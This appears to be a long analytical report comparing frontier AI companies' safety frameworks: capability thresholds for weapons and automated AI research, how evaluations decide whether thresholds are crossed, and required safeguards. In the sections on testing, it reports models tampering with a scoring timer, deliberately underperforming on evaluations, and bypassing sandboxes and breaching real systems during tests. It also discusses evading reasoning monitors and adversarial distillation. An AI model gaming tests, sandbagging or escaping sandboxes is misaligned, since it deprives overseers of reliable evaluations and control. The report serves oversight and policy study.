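| Degree of help | Meaningful help that enables the person to create the threat | Significant help in making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | Enough for the expert to develop the threat, or for the model to complete the technical work itself | Does work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |
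| Harm | Known biological or chemical threats | Weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | A highly dangerous new threat; a model working alone also qualifies with an existing regulated biological threat | Consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse |

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework repeats the definitions of "High" and "Critical" almost word for word as tiers 2 and 3. Tier 1 covers models that add little to public information or give minor help to experts. The heading over these tiers mentions nuclear and radiological weapons, but tiers 2 and 3 describe only biological and chemical threats.

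The same model could meet one of the two lower thresholds but not the other. A model that helps a novice make a dangerous substance but not use it as a weapon would appear to meet OpenAI's "High" threshold but might not meet Anthropic's, which includes deployment. Anthropic's threshold also requires serious potential for catastrophe, whereas OpenAI's refers to known threats generally. However, Anthropic's counts help with obtaining a weapon, which OpenAI's does not mention.

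OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds differ more at the upper level. A model that gives a world-leading specialist the means to create a new pathogen could meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. It would not clearly meet Anthropic's, which concerns a team that has no such specialist and uses the model instead. Anthropic reworded this threshold in version 3.3 of its policy, in May 2026, to bring it closer to the threat it considers most concerning.

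The choice of baseline has a large effect over time. If a company compared each new model with the best tools already available, every model might add only a little, yet together they could make a novice dangerous without any single model crossing the threshold. A fixed baseline date prevents this because all progress since that date counts. It also makes testing harder each year, since a fair comparison requires participants to use 2021 tools, and current search engines and software increasingly have AI built in. A company could instead compare its model with rival models, which a later section covers under marginal risk.

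The degree of help is usually the vaguest part of a threshold. OpenAI gives examples for tier 2, such as accurate, detailed information that a person would get from a subject-matter expert and could not easily find on the open internet. These examples narrow the meaning of "meaningful", but two biologists could still disagree about the same test results. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is clearer because it depends on whether the team could do without the specialist, which can be answered at least in principle.

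### Other ways of writing one

Some thresholds don't require a human actor. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which Astra met, describes what a model can do without human direction, so the danger could come from an attacker or from the model itself.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, set a Critical Capability Level for uplift that includes all four parts. However, the threshold includes added expected harm, so DeepMind cannot apply it using test scores alone. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened the definitions to identify the threats that warrant its most rigorous governance, and that it applies some mitigations before a model reaches a critical level. Version 3.1, from 17 April 2026, added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some domains, so readers now need to know which kind of level a model has reached.

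Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 works backward from catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, and describes threat scenarios that could lead to them. A model reaches the "critical" level if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of these scenarios, and the "high" level if it gives significant uplift toward a scenario without enabling all of it. An advantage of this approach is that Meta has to explain how a capability would lead to a catastrophe. The word "uniquely" is a weakness, because if another available tool already enabled the scenario, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable it, however dangerous both tools were. In effect, Meta's baseline changes as the technology advances, unlike OpenAI's, which is fixed at 2021.

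xAI used numbers. Under the August 2025 version of its Risk Management Framework, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biological and chemical weapons before xAI would deploy it. The model also had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Anyone with the test questions could check such a limit, which is more than one can say of "meaningful" help. But the limit on restricted queries applies to the model's refusals, and a model could know everything about making a weapon and still pass because it declines to answer. A thief who stole its weights and trained the refusals away would then have all of that knowledge. xAI's numbers are closer to a test of safeguards than to a capability threshold.

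The 50% threshold for lying also has no obvious connection to any level of harm. A model that lies in 49% of the tests would pass, and it is hard to argue that 49% is safe but 51% is dangerous.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which state directly how much risk is too much. For instance, a company might promise that its model will not raise the probability of a cyberattack of a given size by more than a given amount. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably, so they recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They think regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is tolerable.

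A calculation shows how a company could get from one to the other. The figures here are purely illustrative. Suppose that society tolerates an added chance of a catastrophe of 1 in 10,000 a year from a model, and that people make 5 serious attempts a year to cause one. If every attempt benefits from the model, then:

- 1 in 10,000, divided by 5 attempts, gives 1 in 50,000. The model may raise the chance of success of each attempt by at most that much.
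- If safeguards deny help to 95% of attempts, only 5% of them benefit, which is one helped attempt every four years on average.
- 1 in 10,000, divided by 0.25 helped attempts a year, gives 1 in 2,500. The model may raise the chance of success by that much for those who do get help.

In general, the permitted rise equals the tolerated yearly chance divided by the number of attempts that get help. Adding the chances this way is accurate enough while they are very small. By reducing that number, good safeguards allow the company to release a more capable model at the same risk, here one that helps twenty times as much. A threshold that describes only capability does not show this relationship.

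Nobody can estimate most of these inputs well. Serious attempts at mass killing with biological weapons have been so rare that any estimate of the yearly number is close to guesswork, and the model could raise that number by encouraging people who would not otherwise have tried. If there are 50 attempts a year instead of 5, the permitted rise for those who get help falls from 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 25,000.

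The effectiveness of safeguards is also uncertain. If they deny help to 80% of attempts rather than 95%, the permitted rise falls to 1 in 10,000. Even an accurate average could mislead, because the attackers who get around the safeguards are likely to be more skilled and also more likely to succeed with the help.

The rise in the chance of success is probably the hardest input to estimate. A company could have novices attempt a task with a model, but if none of N participants succeed, the trial shows with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is below about 3 in N. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 2,500 would take around 7,500 participants. They would also have to attempt the real task, which no ethical trial could allow, so researchers test harmless substitutes and have to guess how success at those translates into success with a weapon.

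What chance to tolerate is a value judgment that no experiment can settle. One person might think 1 in 10,000 is far too high for an event that could kill millions, while another might accept it for a technology that could cure diseases.

The calculation is still useful because it requires a company to state its assumptions and shows when a comfortable conclusion depends on an optimistic guess. But a company that based decisions directly on the result would give a false impression of precision, which supports Koessler and her co-authors' recommendation to act mainly on capability thresholds. OpenAI's practice is roughly consistent with this recommendation. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says that it estimates the severity and probability of harm for every category except manipulation, but its tiers describe abilities and don't include a maximum probability.

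### The hard case of automated AI research

Companies track the automation of AI research because it could make all the other dangers arrive faster than companies can prepare for them. Automation causes no harm by itself, so its threshold has to describe a change in the pace of AI development, whereas weapons thresholds concern a recognizable harm.

Anthropic considers its threshold met in either of two situations. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. For this, Anthropic must observe or expect its models' overall capabilities to progress at double the normal rate, and it must be plausible that the doubling is substantially due to the automation of research rather than to more staff, more computing power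 or general productivity gains.

The normal rate needs a definition too. Under Anthropic's threshold, progress has to be twice as fast as both the rate the company would expect without significant AI contributions to the research and the fastest rate it has observed without such contributions over at least three generations of models.

Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly scale-up, because two years of progress fit into one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a 9-fold "effective scale-up". The threshold for doubled progress is therefore about 81-fold a year (9 times 9) rather than 18-fold.

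Anthropic has repeatedly rewritten its capability threshold for AI research. It added the threshold in October 2024 and split it in March 2025 into the ability to fully automate entry-level research and the ability to cause a dramatic acceleration. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding the lower threshold difficult to apply. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that confidently ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The current policy has no separate threshold for entry-level research.

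Version 3.0, also of February 2026, referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean either that AI doubles the rate at which capabilities improve or that it doubles researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, in April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of improvement. The productivity reading would have set a lower bar, because research also depends on computing power for experiments. Researchers who work twice as fast may spend much of the extra time waiting for results, so doubling their productivity could speed up progress by much less.

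In Version 3.4, in July, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if progress was steady or slowing but would have been far slower without AI. Suppose that scarce computing power would cut the yearly scale-up from 9-fold to 3-fold, but AI brings it back to 9-fold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, because one year at 9-fold equals two years at 3-fold, yet an outside observer would see nothing unusual. Anthropic excluded this case because the threshold is meant to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the creation of better AI systems, which then speed it up further. If other factors keep offsetting AI's contribution, there is a strong argument that the trend will continue rather than accelerate.

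This answer is sensible if the only worry is speed. Companies and governments that could keep up with 9-fold progress before can probably still keep up with it. But the offsetting factors might not last. If new chip factories ended the shortage, progress could jump, and Anthropic would not have crossed a threshold beforehand unless it had foreseen the jump.

If progress stayed steady, AI systems could carry out 90% of a company's research, with humans understanding less and less of it, and still meet neither condition of the threshold. That would be a serious problem if those systems had aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic's separate threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings partly covers this risk, because it applies to AI systems that could manipulate how a company trains their successors. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured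 thresholds for automated research.

OpenAI has an earlier threshold for self-improvement, called "High", which applies when a model's effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Its "Critical" level requires either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a generation's worth of improvement in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's Critical threshold for speed-up is therefore fivefold, while Anthropic's threshold is twofold. Neither company shows why its multiple marks the point of danger, and there may be no way to show it.

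### Precise thresholds and lasting ones

A precise threshold is easier to enforce. If a company promises to act when a model passes a given score, an employee, a journalist or a regulator can compare the score with the promise. Vague wording lets the company interpret its own rule when a strict reading would cost it the most money. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

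Precise thresholds can turn out to be wrong, because the people who write them are guessing about systems that don't exist yet. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic treated a model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards. A year later it decided that this ability, at the levels it had first considered, did not need them, and it turned the trigger into a "checkpoint" that prompts further testing. The change may well have been right, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is correcting a threshold that was too cautious or abandoning one that had become inconvenient. If a company has to make such corrections often, its readers will learn not to take thresholds seriously.

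Even a numerical threshold can leave room for dispute about whether a company has crossed it. When METR investigated Anthropic's progress in autumn 2026, it estimated that the company's benchmark scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. The interval includes values well below and well above a doubling. METR's comparison also differs from the one in Anthropic's policy, which calls for a baseline without significant help from AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders can't easily check whether it had, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent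 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

The verb "expect" mattered more than the number in Anthropic's threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic says it has met the threshold based on what it expects from future models, not what it has observed from current ones. The policy allowed this because its wording is "observe or expect". If Anthropic had written only "observe", it could have waited for the measurements, and a rate of progress takes months to measure. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic admitted it had not always recognized a significant acceleration immediately in the past and might fail to recognize one in time in the future.

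OpenAI has since proposed a much more numerical approach for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), it wants companies to prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set limit, and to base the limits on perplexity combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. It takes little compute to calculate and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what counts as meaningful help. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make a model much more dangerous without changing its perplexity.

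The best threshold probably describes the danger in words and attaches dated numbers that trigger action until the company publishes a reason for changing them. The description stays useful when a benchmark becomes obsolete, and the numbers make it harder for the company to reinterpret the description under pressure. For weapons, the description should cover all four parts, including the baseline that Anthropic omits from its lower threshold and OpenAI omits from its upper one. For automated research, it should cover both the share of the work AI systems do and the speed of progress, because a company could lose track of its own research long before the pace doubles.

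## Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold

A company can't ethically test whether its model would help someone make a real weapon, so it has to test for related abilities and judge what the results imply. A policy should specify when the company tests, how hard it tries to bring out the model's abilities, which results call for closer study, who else tests the model, and how the company makes the final judgement. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 both cover these points in some detail.

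### When to test

Testing before each release is not enough, because developers start using models internally before they release them, and a released model can become more capable when people find better ways to use it.

In 2024 Anthropic assessed models in two stages. A quick preliminary assessment checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. A model qualified if its performance in risky domains had improved as much as it would from a 4-fold increase in training compute. Anthropic calls this measure "effective compute" because it counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. A model also qualified if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of those improvements. Models that qualified were then supposed to complete full testing within about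 a month.

OpenAI's framework ties testing to deployments. It applies to any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a threshold whose risks existing safeguards don't address. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, and agents it uses only internally if they substantially advance the frontier. It also includes an older model if OpenAI starts letting customers fine-tune it or releases its weights, since people could then do more with it. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, the company promises to test a version from partway through development.

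Anthropic's current policy mostly sets deadlines for publishing analyses. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. This deadline doesn't limit how long Anthropic can use a model before making that determination.

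### How hard to try

A test of the ordinary product mostly measures whether the model refuses, as does xAI's limit on restricted queries. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* shows how much ability refusals can hide. OpenAI asked the models long questions about the five stages of making a biological threat. The versions it planned to release refused every question on operational planning, while versions trained not to refuse scored above 20% in every category.

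Anthropic and OpenAI therefore try to test what a realistic attacker could get a model to do. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, testers had to assume that attackers could get around refusals or steal the weights, and had to test models without the safety training that could hide their abilities. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the most capable settings and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). If OpenAI plans to release the weights, it should also test what abilities fine-tuning could add.

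Test results also depend on how many attempts the model gets. In hacking competitions, OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if o3 succeeded at least once in 12 attempts, and o3 solved 59% of the professional-level challenges this way. A model that succeeds 10% of the time will succeed at least once in 12 independent attempts about 72% of the time (1 − 0.9¹²). An attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked needs only one success, so reporting only the 10% rate would badly understate the danger.

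Even a thorough test can miss abilities that users discover later. In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI treats the results of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. OpenAI's 2025 framework took the same position. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, agrees that evaluations give a lower bound but objects that their purpose is to find an upper bound.

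This objection is right that a company needs to know the model can't do much more than the tests found before releasing it without extra safeguards. OpenAI is also right that testing alone can't establish this, so the company has to allow for future improvement. In its 2026 framework, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't specify their size. Anthropic's 2024 policy required informal forecasts of how much further training and better elicitation would improve the results before the next round of tests.

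### Ruling a capability out and confirming it

A low score can be strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability if the test covers something the capability requires. Anthropic reasoned in 2024 that a model could not replace an entry-level researcher if it could not complete a wide range of software engineering tasks lasting two to eight hours, so failing those tasks was enough to rule out the threshold for automated research. A model that completed them might still be unable to do the whole job, so Anthropic would then have to test for the full threshold.

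High scores are weaker evidence because dangerous work requires more than any one test covers. On a multiple-choice test of 350 virology questions, every OpenAI model in the o3 system card scored above the human average of 40%, including the older GPT-4o. OpenAI still judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold. But on open-ended questions about laboratory protocols, all but one of the o3 and o4-mini versions scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with PhDs.

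A high score can also be misleading. A model with internet access may look up the answers, and some models cheat. When METR tested o3 on making a program run faster, the model successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by altering the timer. METR scored those runs as zero, but a tester who missed the cheating could have recorded a large improvement.

To illustrate the difference between the two kinds of evidence with made-up numbers, suppose testers initially think there is a 20% chance that a model could help a novice make a weapon. A model with that ability would pass their test 95% of the time, and a model without it would pass 50% of the time.

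- If the model fails, the chance falls to about 2% (0.2 × 0.05, divided by 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.5).
- If the model passes, the chance rises only to about 32% (0.2 × 0.95, divided by 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5).

A failed test is much less reassuring when elicitation is poor. If testers elicit a model's abilities so poorly that a capable model would pass only 60% of the time, a failure lowers the chance that the model is capable from 20% to only about 17%.

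### Closer study and the final judgement

OpenAI uses two kinds of test. "Scalable evaluations" are automated, and each has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. "Deep dives" take more work and can include attempts by human experts to misuse the model, laboratory studies, and assessments by outside organizations.

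The automated results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders. It can find that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a deep dive. The indicative thresholds don't bind the group, which bases its judgement on all the evidence. Some discretion is reasonable because a high score doesn't confirm a capability. But this discretion means that a reader who knew both the score and the indicative threshold still couldn't tell what OpenAI was obliged to do.

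Anthropic's 2024 policy had a default rule that largely solved the problem of doubt about whether a model had reached a threshold. Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had reached it, so doubt led to stronger safeguards. OpenAI's 2026 framework says that the company has sometimes treated models this way out of caution, but does not promise that it will do so again.

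The current version of Anthropic's policy doesn't include the default rule either. It requires Anthropic to discuss in each Risk Report whether it believes it has crossed a threshold. The threshold for misaligned systems is a partial exception, since it applies as soon as such systems could plausibly carry out serious sabotage.

Outside testers can catch mistakes that the company has missed or would prefer not to find. OpenAI gave five outside groups early access to o3 and o4-mini: the American and British government institutes for AI safety and security, METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception) and Pattern Labs (a security company). Pattern Labs found that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy hacking challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It concluded that o3 would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help, which supported OpenAI's judgement.

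Help from outside evaluators has limits. METR's work lasted 15 days, and OpenAI shared only a subset of its internal results. METR also warned that outsiders can give only limited assurances about a model's safety if they can't test it until training is complete. Under the 2025 framework, outside testing of capabilities depends on OpenAI deciding that a model warrants deeper study, and on such testing being "available and feasible". A stronger policy would require outside testing whenever the company's own tests came close to an indicative threshold.

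### What Anthropic changed in October 2024

Anthropic's first policy was much more specific about testing. Anthropic replaced four of the rules a year later and gives its reasons in the changelog of its current policy.

| Rule in 2023 | Replacement in October 2024 | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests specified in advance | An affirmative case that the model is far enough from the threshold | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and the best tests change too often for the board to approve them in advance |
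| A 6-fold safety buffer | Informal estimates of how scaling and research will change the results | The science was not mature enough to say how large the buffer should be |
| 1% of compute for elicitation | Effort that matches what likely attackers would make | Specific methods can become outdated |
| Full tests after three months of improvements | Full tests after six months of improvements | The shorter interval made teams test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods |

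The buffer was meant to keep a model from crossing a threshold between two tests. If a company tests after every 4-fold increase in effective compute and keeps a 6-fold buffer, a model that barely passes one test can grow 4-fold before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 below the threshold. A longer interval or faster progress would use up that margin.

The main criticism of these changes is that they removed verifiable commitments. An auditor with access to Anthropic's records could have checked whether it spent 1% of compute on elicitation or kept to its three-month interval. It is much harder to check whether testers tried as hard as a realistic attacker, because that depends on assumptions about what attackers would do. Anthropic also judges whether its own affirmative case is convincing.

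Anthropic's reasons are still fairly good. A company can spend 1% of its compute on poor elicitation, and a team that has to retest every three months may never have time to build a better test. The affirmative case is also more demanding in one respect, because Anthropic has to argue that it has covered every threat model that poses substantial risk. Under the old rule, a model could pass the specified tests while being dangerous in a way nobody had thought to test.

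But Anthropic could have added the affirmative case and still kept some of the numbers, such as a minimum level of elicitation and a provisional buffer. Uncertainty about the right buffer justifies revising it as evidence comes in, and perhaps starting with a larger one, more than it justifies having none.

### Three determinations

Companies have had to apply these procedures to real models, and the evidence has usually been ambiguous.

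In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections as a precaution. Its policy required the ASL-3 standard for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had this ability, which was enough to apply the standard under the default rule. It did not claim to have shown that the model had the ability. Anthropic had written in its 2024 policy that there might be a substantial period in which it couldn't rule out the risk even though models were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

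ASL-3 protections include classifiers that screen for dangerous exchanges, access controls, bug bounties and tighter security. The policy also required Anthropic to check that the model didn't need the next level of protection. But Anthropic had narrowed the security standard on 14 May, shortly before applying it. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats it covered, whereas the old one excluded only those working for a state. Anthropic argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the model's restrictions, and that the few employees who might be able to steal the weights added little to it. The argument is plausible, but a precautionary finding gives less assurance if the company can relax the required protections just before they apply.

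OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a product that can carry out tasks on the web, as "High" in biology without definitive evidence that the model had crossed that threshold. In the earlier o3 system card, OpenAI had said that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, and that it expected models to cross the threshold soon. The "High" classification meant that the safeguards for that level had to be in place before ChatGPT agent was released.

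This was a reasonable response. However, OpenAI found that o3 did not reach "High", even though "on the cusp" is hard to reconcile with having confidently ruled the capability out. A company that followed Anthropic's default rule might have applied the stronger safeguards to o3 as well.

OpenAI's finding about GPT-6 Astra changed as evidence came in. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability, based on expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reports that OpenAI called the assessment preliminary and had not yet classified Astra as "Critical". By then OpenAI had begun to isolate its testing environments, restrict access to networks and tools, and strengthen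 the encryption of model weights, and it paused Astra work that did not meet the new requirements.

The evidence was still preliminary on 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, after gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, OpenAI said it believed Astra met the threshold. If it had waited for this finding before acting, Astra would have spent another 25 days under weaker protection.

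Acting early has drawbacks when the finding turns out to be wrong, and sometimes when it is right. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned users that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse. This could slow or stop their tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to demand more proof before they accept that a model is dangerous, so the policy should specify in advance what happens when the evidence is unclear.

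### What makes these judgements harder in 2026

A test is saturated when models score so well that it no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI said in the o3 system card that its long questions on biological threats were approaching this point. In the illustration above, if models without the dangerous ability also passed 95% of the time, a pass would leave the estimate unchanged at 20%. The company would also rarely see the low scores that might reassure it.

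In February 2026, Anthropic could rule out the lower research threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 only by relying on assessments that it found too subjective. In July it acknowledged that its current threshold for automated research had "proven difficult to operationalize". Harder tests help for a while, but the most realistic ones, such as laboratory studies with novices, are also the slowest and most expensive.

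Models that can tell when they are being tested might deliberately underperform. This would make low scores less reliable as evidence, though they are otherwise more informative than high ones. Apollo Research found that o3 and o4-mini sometimes underperformed on evaluations when this helped them achieve a goal the testers had given them. METR saw no sign of deliberate underperformance in o3's outputs but said the outputs would not necessarily reveal it.

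A model's written reasoning may help to reveal whether it is failing a test on purpose. In an analysis that OpenAI added to the o3 system card in April 2026, o3 could rarely follow instructions about how to write its reasoning, and its success rate approached 1% when the reasoning was long. A model with so little control over its reasoning would probably struggle to hide a plan to fail a test. But o3 is an old model, and OpenAI's 2026 framework includes a risk tier for models that can evade this kind of monitoring. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that it will keep meeting its criteria for misaligned systems, partly because AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

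If a company suspects that a model is underperforming, it shouldn't assume that the low score reflects the model's ability. OpenAI's 2025 framework suggests either finding an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or using a conservative upper estimate of what the model could score at its full ability. The second option is cautious, but the estimate will be mostly guesswork if the company doesn't know which results to trust.

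Stronger elicitation can also be dangerous, since it often involves removing a model's refusals and giving it powerful tools. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that models from leading laboratories had bypassed safeguards and sandboxes during testing. Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. Testing therefore needs its own security requirements, which should apply before the company knows how capable the model is.

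Short release schedules make these problems worse. OpenAI says it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needs automated tests that keep up. This makes sense for routine updates, but automated tests are often the first to saturate, and slower studies may not finish by the time the company wants to release the model. Anthropic's Risk Reports don't accompany each release. Since July 2026, they can describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication, which allows a more thorough analysis but can leave out the newest model.

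A company can release models quickly and still make careful decisions if it uses stronger safeguards while slower tests run. OpenAI did roughly this with Astra in August. The greater danger is that a company treats an unfinished investigation as a negative result because the release date has arrived.

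## Safeguards that a threshold calls for

When a model crosses a threshold, its developer should add safeguards that match the danger. In 2023 the UK government suggested that companies commit to specific mitigations at each threshold. Most mitigations in current policies address one of three problems: people misusing a released model, thieves stealing its weights, or the model itself acting harmfully.

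The right combination of safeguards depends on the capability. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a "High" rating in biology calls for security controls and safeguards against misuse. A "High" rating in self-improvement calls only for security controls, presumably because OpenAI worried most about someone stealing such a model. In cybersecurity, a "High" rating calls for all three kinds of protection, since a model that can break into other systems might also be able to escape from OpenAI's own.

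A useful commitment states who the adversary is, how much protection is enough, when it must be in place and how the company will test it.

| | Misuse | Theft of weights | Harmful action by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Users who keep trying to get around the restrictions | Criminals, insiders or states | The model, perhaps working with copies of itself |
| Standard | How much dangerous help these users can get before the company stops them | Which attackers the security should defeat | Which actions the company must prevent, and how fast it must notice the others |
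| Stage | Before release | Once the weights are worth stealing, which may be during training | From the first time the model can use tools |
| Test | Experts and automated attackers try to get dangerous help | Specialists try to break in | Tests that try to provoke misconduct, and replays of past incidents |

### Misuse of a released model

OpenAI's framework describes three ways to argue that malicious users won't cause severe harm. The company can show that the model refuses harmful requests and users can't get around its refusals, that monitoring will stop malicious users before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, or that only trustworthy people have access. Monitoring works best against someone who needs weeks of help, because the company can close the account partway through, but it does little good if a single answer is enough.

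The choice of adversary affects how hard the test has to be. Anthropic's 2025 standard for level 3 required a deployment to be robust to "persistent attempts" at misuse. A filter that blocks every casual request may still fail against a skilled person who tries for a month, so testers need comparable time and skill.

For each safeguard, OpenAI promises to choose a measure of efficacy and a level the safeguard must reach. This is a good structure, but the framework doesn't make clear what those levels are. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the measures against misuse "fine directions" but said it was very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

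### Theft of the weights

The research organization RAND showed how a security standard can name the attacker. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five levels by whom the security can probably stop:

- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professional hackers making opportunistic attempts.
- Level 3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- Level 4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as the intelligence agencies of major states.
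- Level 5: top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions.

With a scale like this, unlike a phrase such as "strong security", people can argue about whether a company has chosen the right attacker to defend against, and testers know whom to imitate. Google DeepMind has used RAND's levels in its framework to recommend security for its thresholds.

Anthropic's 2025 security standards roughly fit RAND's scale. Anthropic meant its level 2 to stop most opportunistic attackers and its level 3 to protect the weights from non-state attackers, and it expected level 4 to protect against states. The fit is imperfect, partly because RAND's level 3 includes insiders, while Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its own level 3 in May 2025. OpenAI's standard is harder to place, and according to the forum post, its principles are too general for anyone to work out a level of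 security from them.

A model's abilities can be copied even when its weights are protected. In adversarial distillation, someone trains a second model on the first model's outputs without permission. The copy can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. A model's written reasoning is especially valuable for this, so OpenAI tries to keep users from extracting it. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attackers recovered this reasoning 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones.

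These figures are more useful than a promise of strong protection. If a copier needs 10,000 pieces of reasoning and the rates apply to every attempt, the copier would have to make about 18,500 attempts against the older model and 5 million against the newer one. Five million attempts would be much harder to hide from monitoring. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and the result depends on how good its automated attackers were.

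### Harmful action by the model

OpenAI's framework lists five possible reasons to believe that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm:

- It can't carry out the necessary tasks on its own.
- It applies human values even in new situations.
- It follows instructions, and the instructions rule out the harm.
- People and other AI systems oversee its actions well enough to stop it.
- It lacks the access or permissions it would need.

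The second and third safeguards depend on the model's alignment, which is hard to verify, while the last two could still work if alignment fails. A policy that relies on alignment alone offers no protection if the company is wrong about the model's alignment.

Testing these safeguards is difficult because a company can't put a model in every situation it might face. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, describes tests of whether models bypass explicit denials, mislead users, take destructive actions or carry out unauthorized requests from other agents. OpenAI also monitors how models behave during training and real use, and has AI agents try to provoke misconduct.

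OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the reverse of what one might expect. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use. This suggests that such tests can show which of two models is safer, but a policy shouldn't treat the rate of misconduct in tests as the rate in real use.

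Outsiders are also beginning to test these safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it.

### Lists of controls, outcomes and arguments

A policy can require particular controls or a particular result. Anthropic's level 2 standard of 2025 was partly a list of controls: security reviews of vendors and suppliers, physical security, published model cards, and a bug bounty for people who find ways around the model's restrictions. An auditor can check whether each item exists. But a company can have every item and still have its model weights stolen, because the list may omit the weakness a thief exploits.

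In 2023 Anthropic also listed measures for level 3, such as automated detection of misuse and tiered access. In October 2024 it replaced them with outcomes, namely resistance to persistent misuse and to theft by non-state attackers. Anthropic said that AI changes too quickly for it to foresee which measures will suit models far beyond the current frontier, and that it wanted a flexible approach that other companies could adopt.

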